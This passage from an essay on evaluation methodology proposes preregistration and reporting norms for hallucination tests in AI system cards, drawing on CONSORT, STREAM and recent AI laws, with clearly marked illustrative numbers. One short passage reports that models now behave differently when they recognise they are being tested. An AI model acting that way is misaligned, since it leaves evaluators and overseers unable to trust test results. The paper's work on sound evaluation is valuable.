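Only the final test behind a published claim needs a plan. Engineers test a model hundreds of times while they build it, and they can't write a plan for each test. They use those earlier tests to guide their own work, not to support public claims. Because development is iterative, Hullman and colleagues split their form into two parts. Researchers specify the problem and the measure of success before training, then fill in the details of the model after training but before they touch the final test data.

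**A developer can run the test first and register it afterwards.** This is the most serious objection, because a private run may take only a few hours and leave no public trace. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers must confirm that they haven't started collecting data. A company that had already run the test would have to lie on the form, which it might regret if an employee exposed the lie, but the template can't prevent this.

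Technical records help a little more. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) published hashes of its test logs, each of which records the exact version of the code that produced it. Readers can check that the scoring rules came before the results in those logs. But a developer that keeps its own logs can leave out unfavorable runs.

A better solution is to make the private run impossible. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes a protocol for testing AI research agents in which an evaluator keeps the final scores sealed until the plan's rules have determined which result counts. Every test that starts also uses up part of a fixed error budget, the total allowed chance of a false success, even if the tester abandons the test. Suppose the budget is 5%, split equally across five tests. A developer that abandons two tests has only 3% left for the other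 three and cannot start again with a fresh 5%.

A developer can get similar protection without an outside evaluator by registering a test on data that does not exist yet, such as next week's conversations. This keeps the developer from selecting a lucky result. But it could still try several kinds of test privately and register the kind on which its model really does best, so readers have to judge whether it chose a sensible question.

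Publishing a test plan gives the developer that wrote it no new opportunity to train to the test, because it already knows what the plan contains. The risk is greater when many companies take the same test, but testers can then publish the method and keep the questions secret. Defense One (2026) reports that NIST's new voluntary testing programme provides "blind" data that is not meant for training. The programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it won't settle arguments about hallucination for now.

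**Some test plans are dangerous to publish.** A detailed plan for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon might itself help someone make one. The developer can instead publish a hash of the plan or give the plan to a trusted outsider. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, gives full credit for the second option. Plans for hallucination tests carry little of this risk, so hallucination is a good subject for a first attempt at registration.

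Models ship within weeks, so a company that had to wait for a registry's approval just before a launch might skip the test altogether. A registry that only records the date of registration would cause almost no delay. A developer could also write one standing plan, reuse it for every model, and register only the changes. OpenAI published hallucination results in July, August, September and October of 2026, so it would have used such a plan at least four times, and the results would have been easier to compare.

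These replies make a fairly strong case for registering one main hallucination test per model, but not for registering every number in a card of several hundred pages. That would take much more work, and few readers would check.

### A plan for a hallucination test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model, B, makes fewer factual errors than its old model, A. It could register this plan:

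| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Does B make fewer factual errors than A in ordinary use? |
| Primary outcome | Share of responses with at least one factual error, out of all responses, including abstentions |
| Sample | 4,000 random conversations that ask for facts, from the week after registration |
| Settings | Default reasoning effort, web search on, one response per model to each conversation |
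| Grader | A named version of a language model, with published instructions; people recheck 400 responses |
| Analysis | A's error rate minus B's, with a 95% confidence interval |
| Rule for the claim | "Fewer errors" only if the whole interval is above zero |
| Secondary outcomes | Abstention rate; claim-level error rate; error rate on medical, legal and financial questions |
| Stopping rule | One run; a second only if more than 1% of responses are missing |
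| If B changes before launch | New run on a new week of conversations |
| Publication | All runs appear in the system card, whatever the results |

The developer chose the sample size by assuming that A errs in 10% of responses and that an improvement to 8% would be worth detecting. If the two models' errors are independent, 4,000 conversations give about an 88% chance of confirming that improvement. With 500, the chance would be about 20%.

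Suppose A turns out to err in 10.0% of responses and B in 8.3%. The difference is 1.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.0, so the developer may say that B makes fewer errors. A stricter plan could have led to a different conclusion. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* requires the lower end of the interval to reach the smallest gain that would be useful:

lower bound of (new score − old score) ≥ smallest useful gain.

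If the developer had set that gain at 1 point, B would have failed, because the lower bound is 0.4. A developer that could pick the rule after seeing the result would naturally pick the one that B passes.

The secondary outcomes might also change how readers see the improvement. If A declined 2% of the requests and B declined 6%, B may have made fewer errors simply because it answered less often. If the error rate on medical, legal and financial questions fell from 12% to 6%, the developer could truthfully advertise "50% fewer errors" on those questions. But under the plan, the main result is the 17% reduction, as anyone who reads the plan can see.

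## Reporting checklists and whether they work

If researchers report only that patients "improved", readers cannot tell whether they used the measure they had planned to use. A public plan is therefore of little use unless the report is detailed enough to compare with it. A reporting checklist sets out the details every report must include.

### CONSORT

In the early 1990s, two groups of researchers and editors each drew up a list of what a report of a randomised trial should contain. They combined their lists in 1996 as CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials. Revisions followed in 2001, 2010 and 2025. For the latest one, 317 people rated possible changes in an online survey with three rounds, and 30 experts then discussed the results over two days. The revisers added seven items, changed three and deleted one. The checklist now has 30 items, including a new section on open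 science, and comes with a diagram for showing how many patients remained at each stage. (An extension called CONSORT-AI covers trials of AI tools in medical care, but not benchmark tests.)

Six topics on the list are especially relevant to system cards:

| Topic | What the report must include | What a reader might then notice |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Registry, number and date | The sponsor registered the trial after it began |
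| Protocol and analysis plan | Where to find both | The main outcome in the article is not the planned one |
| Changes after the start | Important changes, including unplanned outcomes and analyses, with reasons | The researchers added an outcome late in the trial |
| Participant flow | Number of patients assigned, treated and analysed in each group, with reasons for losses | Many more patients left the drug group than the placebo group |
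| Harms | How the researchers defined and assessed harms, and how many occurred in each group | They counted only the harms that patients mentioned unprompted |
| Funding | Who paid, and what part the funder played | The manufacturer's own staff analysed the data |

A checklist cannot make a trial valid. A company that tests its new drug against a rival drug at half the usual dose can complete every item honestly. The checklist does require the company to state the dose, but only doctors who read beyond the conclusion and know the usual dose can see that the comparison was unfair.

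### What happens when journals endorse it

Hundreds of medical journals endorse CONSORT. In a 2012 Cochrane review, Lucy Turner and colleagues examined whether endorsement makes trial reports more complete. They combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in endorsing journals were more complete than those in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, although only five differences were statistically significant.

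The biggest difference was for allocation concealment, which means hiding the next patient's assignment from the person who enrols patients. Without it, a doctor could steer sicker patients into one group. In endorsing journals, 45% of reports described allocation concealment adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. Even in endorsing journals, more than half of reports did not describe it adequately, although it had been on the checklist since 1996.

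Endorsement may not have caused the gap, because journals that endorse CONSORT may also have better editors or attract more careful researchers. Fewer than one in ten of the evaluations adjusted for such differences.

Later experiments suggest that a checklist does little unless someone uses it to check the article. In a trial across 46 journals, Sally Hopewell and colleagues (2016) gave some authors an online tool that built a CONSORT checklist for their type of study. Their revised papers were hardly more complete than those of authors without the tool. Benjamin Speich and colleagues (2023) had journals remind peer reviewers of the most important checklist items, which also made no clear difference. But in a small trial at *BMJ Open*, David Blanco and colleagues (2020) told authors which items were missing or unclear in their manuscripts, and the revised papers were more complete.

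This fits what COMPare found, since the journals it audited endorsed CONSORT but did not enforce it. Authors often complete the checklist by writing a page number beside each item, which helps only if an editor checks that page. AI developers publish their own system cards, so no editor can send back an incomplete one.

### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is probably the closest AI equivalent of CONSORT, though it covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI, Stanford and other institutions wrote it in 2025 in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They also provided examples of good reporting and a three-page template.

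The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | Which results would rule a danger in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions; whether anyone compared an automated grader with people |
| Elicitation (getting the model to do its best) | 3 | Exact model version; safeguards switched on during the test |
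| Performance | 3 | Margin of error; number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How well human experts did, and how the developer recruited them |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion; notable disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, so no more than 23 can apply to any one test. For example, three apply only if people grade the answers, and three others apply only if a model does.

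For each criterion, a report gets partial credit if it meets only the minimum requirements, and full credit if it also contains all or most of the further details requested. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

The criteria on interpretation go further than CONSORT. Under them, developers should state how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether there was notable disagreement about what the results meant. A company may have only days between a worrying result and a planned launch, and readers would want to know if some of its staff thought the result was a reason to wait.

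STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full credit for a poor test that it described well.

### Three reports scored against STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed at the time. These are some of the results:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
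|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Laboratory protocols, open-ended | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Developers could improve their reporting a good deal just by copying each other. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports earned partial or full credit on some test. For example, all three companies used the same test of virology problems, but only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave scores for human experts.

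No report met the other seven criteria. Most notably, none had a sample question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance from the model, or a concrete description of the results that would have led to a different conclusion.

Missing details can change what readers conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test.

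The version of that test also affected how o3 compared with the older o1. Both scored 59% on the single-choice version, where each question has one correct choice. That suggests no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires a model to pick out every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed that it used the single-choice version, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI could have done little more than warn that an easier test might hide a difference.

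Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without a sample question, readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. They can still use the number of questions to estimate the margin of error, which is roughly 17 percentage points either way if a model gets about half of them right.

The scores involve some judgement. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately, and all three then settled any disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They invited the companies to object. But all three had helped write STREAM. Someone who considers some of its criteria unnecessary would also give less weight to a low score.

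The comparison also cannot show whether STREAM works, because all three companies published their reports before STREAM existed. To measure its effect, someone would have to score newer reports the same way. Ideally, they would also score sections that STREAM does not cover, such as those on hallucination, to check whether reporting had improved everywhere for other reasons.

### Cards for other tests

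In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short evaluation summary for any general-purpose model. They reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and found three broad problems: outsiders cannot repeat the tests, readers struggle to find or understand the results, and developers offer no clear way to challenge them. Their card lists the languages and kinds of input the developer tested. For each ability, it gives the benchmark, the metric, the prompting method and the score. It also has space for safety tests and outside risk assessments.

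Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for three models from public documents, writing "N.A." wherever they found nothing. The cards for Qwen3-4B and Gemini Flash 2.0 have no safety results. Google's launch post for Gemini mentioned an internal safety review but gave no findings. OLMo 2's developers averaged six safety tests into a single score of 80.6, so readers cannot tell how the model did on any one risk, such as hallucination.

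Gaps like these are easier to see on a card than in a long report, but "N.A." is ambiguous. It could mean that Google never ran a safety test on Gemini Flash 2.0, or that it ran several and kept the results private. A better form would make the developer choose between "not done" and "not disclosed". The prompting column is similarly unclear, because when Dhar and colleagues could not find out how the testers had prompted a model, they put its score under "alternative prompting", which readers could mistake for a known method.

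Neither format includes much about the people who run the test. *Audit Cards* (2025) addresses this with six topics, including who the evaluators were, what access they had and who reviewed their work. Most of the reports examined for the paper left out the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

All these formats require someone to fill in a form. Reuel and colleagues object that this duplicates work and that developers have rarely adopted such forms. They instead use software to assemble Evaluation Cards (a separate project from EvalCards) from public databases of results, benchmarks and models. They first reviewed 52 papers to decide what a card should contain, and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy specialists.

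An Evaluation Card shows in full where each score came from. If a developer claims that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH", for example, the card shows that Artificial Analysis ran a 500-question version of the test and scored it by accuracy. The card also shows whether the published settings are enough to rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it is comparable with other scores. Policymakers can read warnings about these issues in plain language, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

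Reuel and colleagues applied the format to their collection of published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test. Most tests have only two such settings, the temperature and the maximum length of the response. Results from tests of agents never included the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent.

The median benchmark had a documentation score of 10.7%, equivalent to three of 28 fields. This probably understates how well the benchmarks are documented, because many of the fields come from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions that covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For the others, the information may exist in a paper that the software had not read. An automatic card saves developers work, but it can only show that a detail is missing from the databases.

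### Official guidance and a consensus

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guide for outside evaluators, not developers. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, nor does it cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It therefore applies to a quiz of short factual questions but arguably not to a test of how often a model makes things up in ordinary conversation.

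UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced the guide in July 2026 together with several posts by other members. One of these, *What information should AI evaluators share?* by ISED, Canada's innovation ministry, also applies to developers. It has a short list of what every evaluator should disclose: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

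ISED also distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more sensitive material, and the developer may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. An evaluator could then report how many jailbreaks worked without publishing the jailbreaks.

ISED expects report templates to become more common, but warns that very rigid ones could encourage gaming. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists how flexible templates should be among the questions the Network's members had not agreed on. A fixed template makes reports easier to compare, and a developer that can skip items will tend to skip the awkward ones. But a template designed for multiple-choice questions would be a poor fit for a test of an agent. CONSORT handles this with one core checklist and extensions for particular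 kinds of trial.

Outside government, the group Evals-Consensus published guidance in 2026 on how to build, document, maintain, use and report AI evaluations. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) calls it the first consensus guidance of its kind. The group held a public consultation and used the Delphi method, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The survey for CONSORT 2025 used the same method. The Evals-Consensus process is probably the one in which participants agreed on 27 of 32 proposed practices.

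Agreement on that scale is useful because it makes it harder for developers to object that experts disagree about what to report, but it is not evidence that the practices improve reports. Individuals and organisations around the world have signed a statement of support, but so far this resembles a journal's endorsement of CONSORT.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them against attacks. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those who follow the code send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of these models, with their evaluation results and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the Act's rules on these models.

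The code sets standards for the tests as well as the reports. As the International Network notes in its guide, evaluations must show internal validity (the result is not an artefact of the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility. In some cases, developers must also bring in independent evaluators. The AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators need, and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

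The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information from it. The code concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a developer could follow it without publishing any hallucination rate.

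California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and relies more on publication. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The law has no list of details like STREAM's, so a developer chooses the tests behind its risk summary and decides whether to mention the number of questions, the grader or the margin of error. Regulators in Europe can request more information, but a reader in California has only the published summary.

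### Disclosure as a formality

Developers might complete any checklist and still tell readers little. For example, OpenAI reported that people agreed with its hallucination grader for GPT-5 75% of the time. That figure would count as a comparison under a criterion like STREAM's, even though readers can learn little from it about the grader's accuracy.

A completed checklist could even make a weak test more persuasive. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that create and sell AI also help to design and promote the evaluations, which serve as both marketing and governance tools. They argue that policymakers invoke evaluations as if they were standards, which normally come from deliberation among experts. A completed checklist would strengthen the impression that evaluations are standards.

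A checklist could also lead developers to publish fewer tests. If each test requires 23 details, a company under pressure to launch may drop the ones that are hardest to document. However, STREAM argues that a common standard can make reporting more efficient because it leaves less doubt about what is essential. Reporting may also take less work if developers can record the details automatically.

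These are good reasons not to rely on the form alone, but even a reluctant answer gives outsiders something to check. Once a developer has reported using 400 questions and a particular grader, it cannot quietly switch to 200 questions and another grader next time. A blank also shows outsiders what the developer did not report, as long as the format makes the blank visible.

The medical experiments also suggest that for a checklist to be more than a formality, someone has to check the report against it and tell its authors what is missing. Reed and colleagues did almost the same for three companies, using only public documents, so they needed no one's permission. An outside group could do this after every major launch. Unlike an editor, it could not force a developer to add the missing details, but it could publish the scores side by side, and companies would probably not want to be seen disclosing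 much less than their rivals.

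## A reporting standard for system cards

A standard for hallucination tests can borrow most of its rules from existing checklists, although none of them was written for such tests. In the table, "new" marks a norm, or part of one, that goes beyond existing standards.

### Ten norms

| Norm | Fault it answers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the error and the unit | Two rates for one model may measure different things | STREAM asks for the scoring method; a definition of a false claim is new |
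| 2. Publish the numbers of correct, partly correct, wrong and declined answers | The same answers can give very different rates | Adapted from CONSORT's patient-flow diagram |
| 3. State the prompts, tools, settings and grader, with the grader's error rates | Any of these can change the result | STREAM; separate rates for missed errors and false alarms are new |
| 4. Name a primary outcome before testing the final model | A developer can pick its best result afterwards | CONSORT; Carro and colleagues |
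| 5. Report every planned outcome | Unfavourable results can disappear | CONSORT |
| 6. List changes since the last card, with reasons, and run the old test once more beside the new one | Readers can't tell a better model from an easier test | CONSORT covers changes within a trial; the rest is new |
| 7. Give confidence intervals | A small difference may be due to chance | CONSORT; STREAM |
| 8. State how many checkpoints and variants the developer tested | The best of several versions tends to look better than it is | New |
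| 9. Say who ran the test, who paid and who could redact the results | The seller may control what readers see | CONSORT; *Audit Cards*; the power to redact is new |
| 10. Match the headline claim to the primary outcome, and give absolute rates | A launch post can quote the largest relative gain | CONSORT covers absolute and relative effects; the rule for headlines is new |

GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 depends heavily on whether the unit is the individual claim or the whole response. The blogger karozieminski, citing OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, reports that the model did about 23% better on individual claims but only 3% better on whole responses, because it puts more facts in each answer. Readers also confuse the two units. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), a news story, misread a 9.6% error rate among GPT-5's claims as meaning that roughly one in ten responses could contain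 a hallucination.

Anthropic already comes close to publishing full counts. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a walkthrough of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 60.1% of questions correctly on the 100Q-Hard test and was unsure about 12.9%. If no answers were partly correct, the other 27.0% were wrong, and readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. By contrast, readers have to work out GPT-5.5's share of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience from the hallucination rate and the 57% accuracy that The Decoder reports.

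For longer answers, the developer would count true and false claims, responses with at least one error, and requests the model declined.

A system card should describe the grader in as much detail as the prompts. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran 13 open-source models on the prompts from five tests of whether models give harmful answers. They scored the same responses with all five tests' graders, so only the grading differed. On the prompts from one test, ForbiddenQuestions, that test's own grader, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, marked 97% of responses unsafe. The grader from JailbreakBench, which looks for specific harmful details, marked about 12% unsafe.

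Changing the grader moved the results more than changing the prompts for eight of the 13 models, a comparison Khan and Hadfield-Menell call suggestive. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but the ones in the middle, for which a buyer most needs a reliable comparison, moved much more. A developer should therefore publish the grading instructions as well as the grader's name. The name matters because, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes, automated graders have favoured models from their own family.

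A developer that names a primary outcome in advance has to separate its final test from the many it runs during development. Carro and colleagues suggest specifying at the outset which tests will track progress and which will judge the finished model. This separation also helps when a developer chooses among checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. The checkpoint with the lowest error rate may have scored well partly by luck, and testing it on new prompts removes that advantage.

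When a developer replaces a test, running the old one once more shows readers whether the new model also improved on it, but doesn't give them a formula for converting old scores into new ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examines such links between tests and warns that MMLU-Pro, the successor to the knowledge test MMLU, changed both the content and the procedure.

The numbers should also appear in the text or a table. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 published claims about language models that developers had shrunk to make them cheaper to run. It could not assess four, including two of the most cited results in the field, because the sample size or baseline was missing or because the main evidence was only a picture of a chart.

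*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that many system cards also mention third-party evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about the evaluators' methods.

### GPT-5.5 Instant's entry, rewritten

OpenAI's claim of "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" on high-stakes prompts is a good test of these norms. This is what readers can learn about it from the launch post and the text of the card's hallucination section:

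| Detail | What OpenAI discloses |
|---|---|
| Comparison model | GPT-5.3 Instant |
| Prompts | Difficult medical, legal and financial requests; no number or examples |
| Absolute rates | In a chart, for claims and for responses |
| Meaning of "fewer" | Unclear: fewer false claims in total, or a smaller share of claims |
| Grader | A language model with web access; no name or error rates |
| Declined requests | Nothing |
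| Settings | Nothing specific to this test |
| Confidence interval | Nothing |
| When OpenAI chose its main result | Nothing |
| Number of versions tested | Nothing |

OpenAI gives many such details elsewhere in the same card. It reports that a virology test had 350 questions, and that 19 scientists with PhDs provided the human baseline for a test on laboratory protocols. It also says it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in a hacking test because it had trouble setting up the others. It could presumably have given similar details for the hallucination tests.

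An entry that followed the norms might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Any factual error that the grader finds | OpenAI's definition |
| Hard cases | Outdated statements count; guesses that the model labels as guesses do not | Illustrative |
| Grader | A named language model with web access, which misses 15% of false claims and wrongly flags 1% of true ones | Illustrative, except for the web access |
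| Settings | Low reasoning effort, web search on, one response per prompt | Illustrative |
| Primary outcome | Share of responses with an error on factuality-heavy prompts, registered on 10 April 2026 | Illustrative, but OpenAI does call this its primary prompt set |
| Changes since GPT-5.2 | Harder prompts; minor errors now count in the response-level rate. On the old test, responses with major errors fell from 7.0% to 6.0% | Real changes, illustrative rates |
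| Versions tested | Six checkpoints on other prompts; only the final model on these | Illustrative |
| Control | OpenAI ran and paid for the test, and redacted nothing | Illustrative, except that the test was internal |

The results would follow in a second table. Its numbers are illustrative, but they fit OpenAI's real reductions of 52.5% on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% on user-flagged ones.

| Outcome | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Reduction in points (95% interval) |
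|---|---|---|---|
| **Primary:** factuality-heavy responses with an error | 800 of 4,000 (20.0%) | 640 of 4,000 (16.0%) | 4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| Factuality-heavy requests declined | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 120 of 4,000 (3.0%) | −1.0 (−1.7 to −0.3) |
| False claims, high-stakes | 800 of 10,000 (8.0%) | 380 of 9,500 (4.0%) | 4.0 (2.9 to 5.1) |
| False claims, user-flagged | 1,000 of 10,000 (10.0%) | 627 of 9,500 (6.6%) | 3.4 (2.2 to 4.6) |

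With these results, the launch post would lead with "16% of responses to fact-heavy prompts contained an error, down from 20%". OpenAI could still mention the 52.5% drop in false claims, provided it called this a secondary result and said the number fell from 800 to 380. Readers would also see that the new model made slightly fewer claims and declined more requests, which may explain a small part of the improvement.

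With the grader's error rates from the entry above, readers could also correct the results:

measured rate = 0.85 × true rate + 0.01 × (1 − true rate).

On high-stakes prompts, the measured rates of 8.0% and 4.0% therefore correspond to true rates of about 8.3% and 3.6%. The true improvement would be 57%, compared with a measured 50%, so a developer whose model has improved can benefit from disclosing its grader's errors.

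### Where trials are a poor guide

Two models can answer the same prompts, which allows a more precise comparison than in a clinical trial, where assignment must be random because no patient can take both treatments under identical conditions. OpenAI already makes this kind of comparison for disallowed content in the GPT-5.5 Instant card. It applies a McNemar test, which uses only the prompts on which the two models had different results. In the invented example, suppose both models made an error on the same 500 factuality-heavy prompts. That leaves 300 prompts on which only the old model failed and 140 on which only the new one did. A paired analysis narrows the interval for the primary outcome from 2.3–5.7 points to about 3.0–5.0. In a hallucination test, how the developer selects the prompts therefore matters more than how it assigns them to models.

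Unlike a patient's heart in a clinical trial, an AI model can be trained on the test used to evaluate it, deliberately or by accident. A system card therefore needs an item that CONSORT lacks, stating whether the developer built the test before or after training and whether the model could have seen it. OpenAI added some of this information to the GPT-6 Astra card on 9 September, when it clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access so that developers cannot train on them.

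Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that they now do. Fully describing the test would not solve this problem, but using real conversations as prompts may help.

Drugs often stay on sale for decades, long enough for researchers to repeat trials and pool the results. GPT-5.3 Instant came out in March 2026, according to DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant*, and OpenAI replaced it as the default in May. Paying users could keep it for three more months, so an outsider who wanted to check the 52.5% had until about August, even with the right prompts. A developer that compares a new model with an old one should keep the old one available to testers for longer, perhaps a year.

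Outsiders can rerun many AI tests within days, whereas repeating a drug trial can take years. The Next Web (2026) reported that nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra when the model came out, but Artificial Analysis published its own results six days later. For a public test, exact settings may be more useful to readers than a registered plan, because anyone who doubts the score can run the test again. A registered plan matters most for private tests, such as those using OpenAI's user-flagged conversations.

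### Objections

Measuring the grader's errors probably takes more work than any other part of the standard. If people check 2,000 claims and spend five minutes on each, this takes about 167 hours, or four weeks of one person's work. Most of the other items take little work. STREAM sets a more demanding standard, and many of its sample answers are only a few sentences long. Carro and colleagues say their procedure can take more resources than the alternatives because testers have to keep records throughout, but they expect to recover some of those resources by running fewer badly designed tests.

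They also say that their procedure is a poor fit for very short timelines and for routine tests with settled methods. This objection partly applies to hallucination tests, which developers run at nearly every launch. But a standing plan would save most of the work, and developers need to recheck the grader only when they change it or its instructions, or use a very different kind of prompt. A developer that has no time even to fill in the results should postpone the headline claim, but it can still release the model on schedule.

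Some details are dangerous or private. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for conference papers:

- **Public:** Anyone can get what they need to rerun the test, and the claim has full support.
- **Controlled:** Independent reviewers examine the sensitive material in confidence, and readers get a summary with reasons for the redactions. The claim has strong but qualified support.
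- **Restricted:** No outsider can examine the material. The researchers may mention the result as context, but they may not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

The third level is the most useful because it puts developers at a disadvantage for keeping tests secret. Under the same rule, a system card could report a secret test of biological knowledge but could not cite it as proof that the model is below a danger threshold. Hallucination prompts taken from real conversations can be private even without names. A trusted outsider could inspect a sample of them and check whether the card describes them fairly.

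Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that few people are qualified to do such reviews and that many of them have ties to the companies. They would exclude anyone who had worked with the company in the previous five years, which would make the shortage worse.

A small developer may not be able to afford thousands of prompts or weeks of human checking, but it can still state what it did. With 300 prompts and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way. That is too wide to prove a small improvement but narrow enough to rule out an error rate of 50%. Developers who build on another company's model could also cite that company's results for the unmodified model and test only what they changed.

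Identical forms might also make different tests look comparable. If two developers each report that 5% of responses contain an error, buyers will be tempted to treat the models as equal, although one developer may have used much harder prompts. The five tests that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared gave very different results, even though they all took their categories of harm from major AI companies' usage policies. The norms make such differences visible but don't remove them. To rank models from different companies, an evaluator has to give them all the same test, and preferably one who doesn't sell any of the models.

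Reuel and colleagues make the broader objection that another standard alone will not fix a coordination problem. But the software that assembles their Evaluation Cards can collect the number of declined answers only if the developer has published it. Developers should therefore also release their entries in a machine-readable format.

### A minimum set and ways to enforce it

Some of the norms need only information that a developer already has. These can form a minimum set for every published hallucination rate:

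- the definition of an error, and the unit
- the counts, including declined requests
- the model version, main settings and name of the grader
- a confidence interval
- who ran and paid for the test, and who could redact the results
- a headline with absolute rates that matches the outcome the card calls primary

The full set adds the grader's error rates, a registered plan, every planned outcome, the rerun of the old test and the number of versions tested. It suits large developers and any claim a company uses in advertising or to justify a release.

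Developers could adopt the minimum set voluntarily at their next launch, and several already follow parts of it. But they can stop following it when a result is embarrassing. Medical journals' experience with CONSORT also suggests that endorsing a checklist achieves little unless someone checks that reports follow it.

Outside groups could do this checking from public documents, but they could not detect a planned outcome the developer never published, or a seventh checkpoint when the card mentions six. An auditor with access to the company's records could find both. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that independent evaluators should above all judge whether a test's design is good enough to support the claim, which a form cannot do.

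Large buyers have more leverage than most readers because the developer could lose a sale. A hospital group or a government department could require the minimum set in its contracts and ask for separate counts on the medical or legal questions that matter to it. But the developer may provide this information under a confidentiality agreement, which would not help the millions of people who use a chatbot without negotiating a contract. Contracts should therefore require the developer to publish the entry.

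Research conferences can also apply pressure. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to start by adding a few questions for papers that make safety claims about the most capable models, including whether every number has a measure of uncertainty. Confidential reviews would follow in the second year, for at most five papers at a time. From the third year, penalties would range from a request for revision to rejection. The phased start is a good model for system cards, but a conference can't reject those, because developers publish them themselves.

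Only a law can make an unwilling developer follow a reporting standard, and existing laws concentrate on catastrophic risks. In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives the bill's full title, which includes "Independent Evaluation, and Reporting". A law that required a specific hallucination test would soon be out of date, because tests become too easy and developers learn to train for them. It would be better to require developers to report the counts, the changes and the name of whoever controlled the results, and to leave the choice of test open.

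The quickest route is probably for outside groups to score the cards against the minimum set and for large buyers to use those scores. Legislators could later require the full set for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a misleading result can harm people who never chose to use the model.
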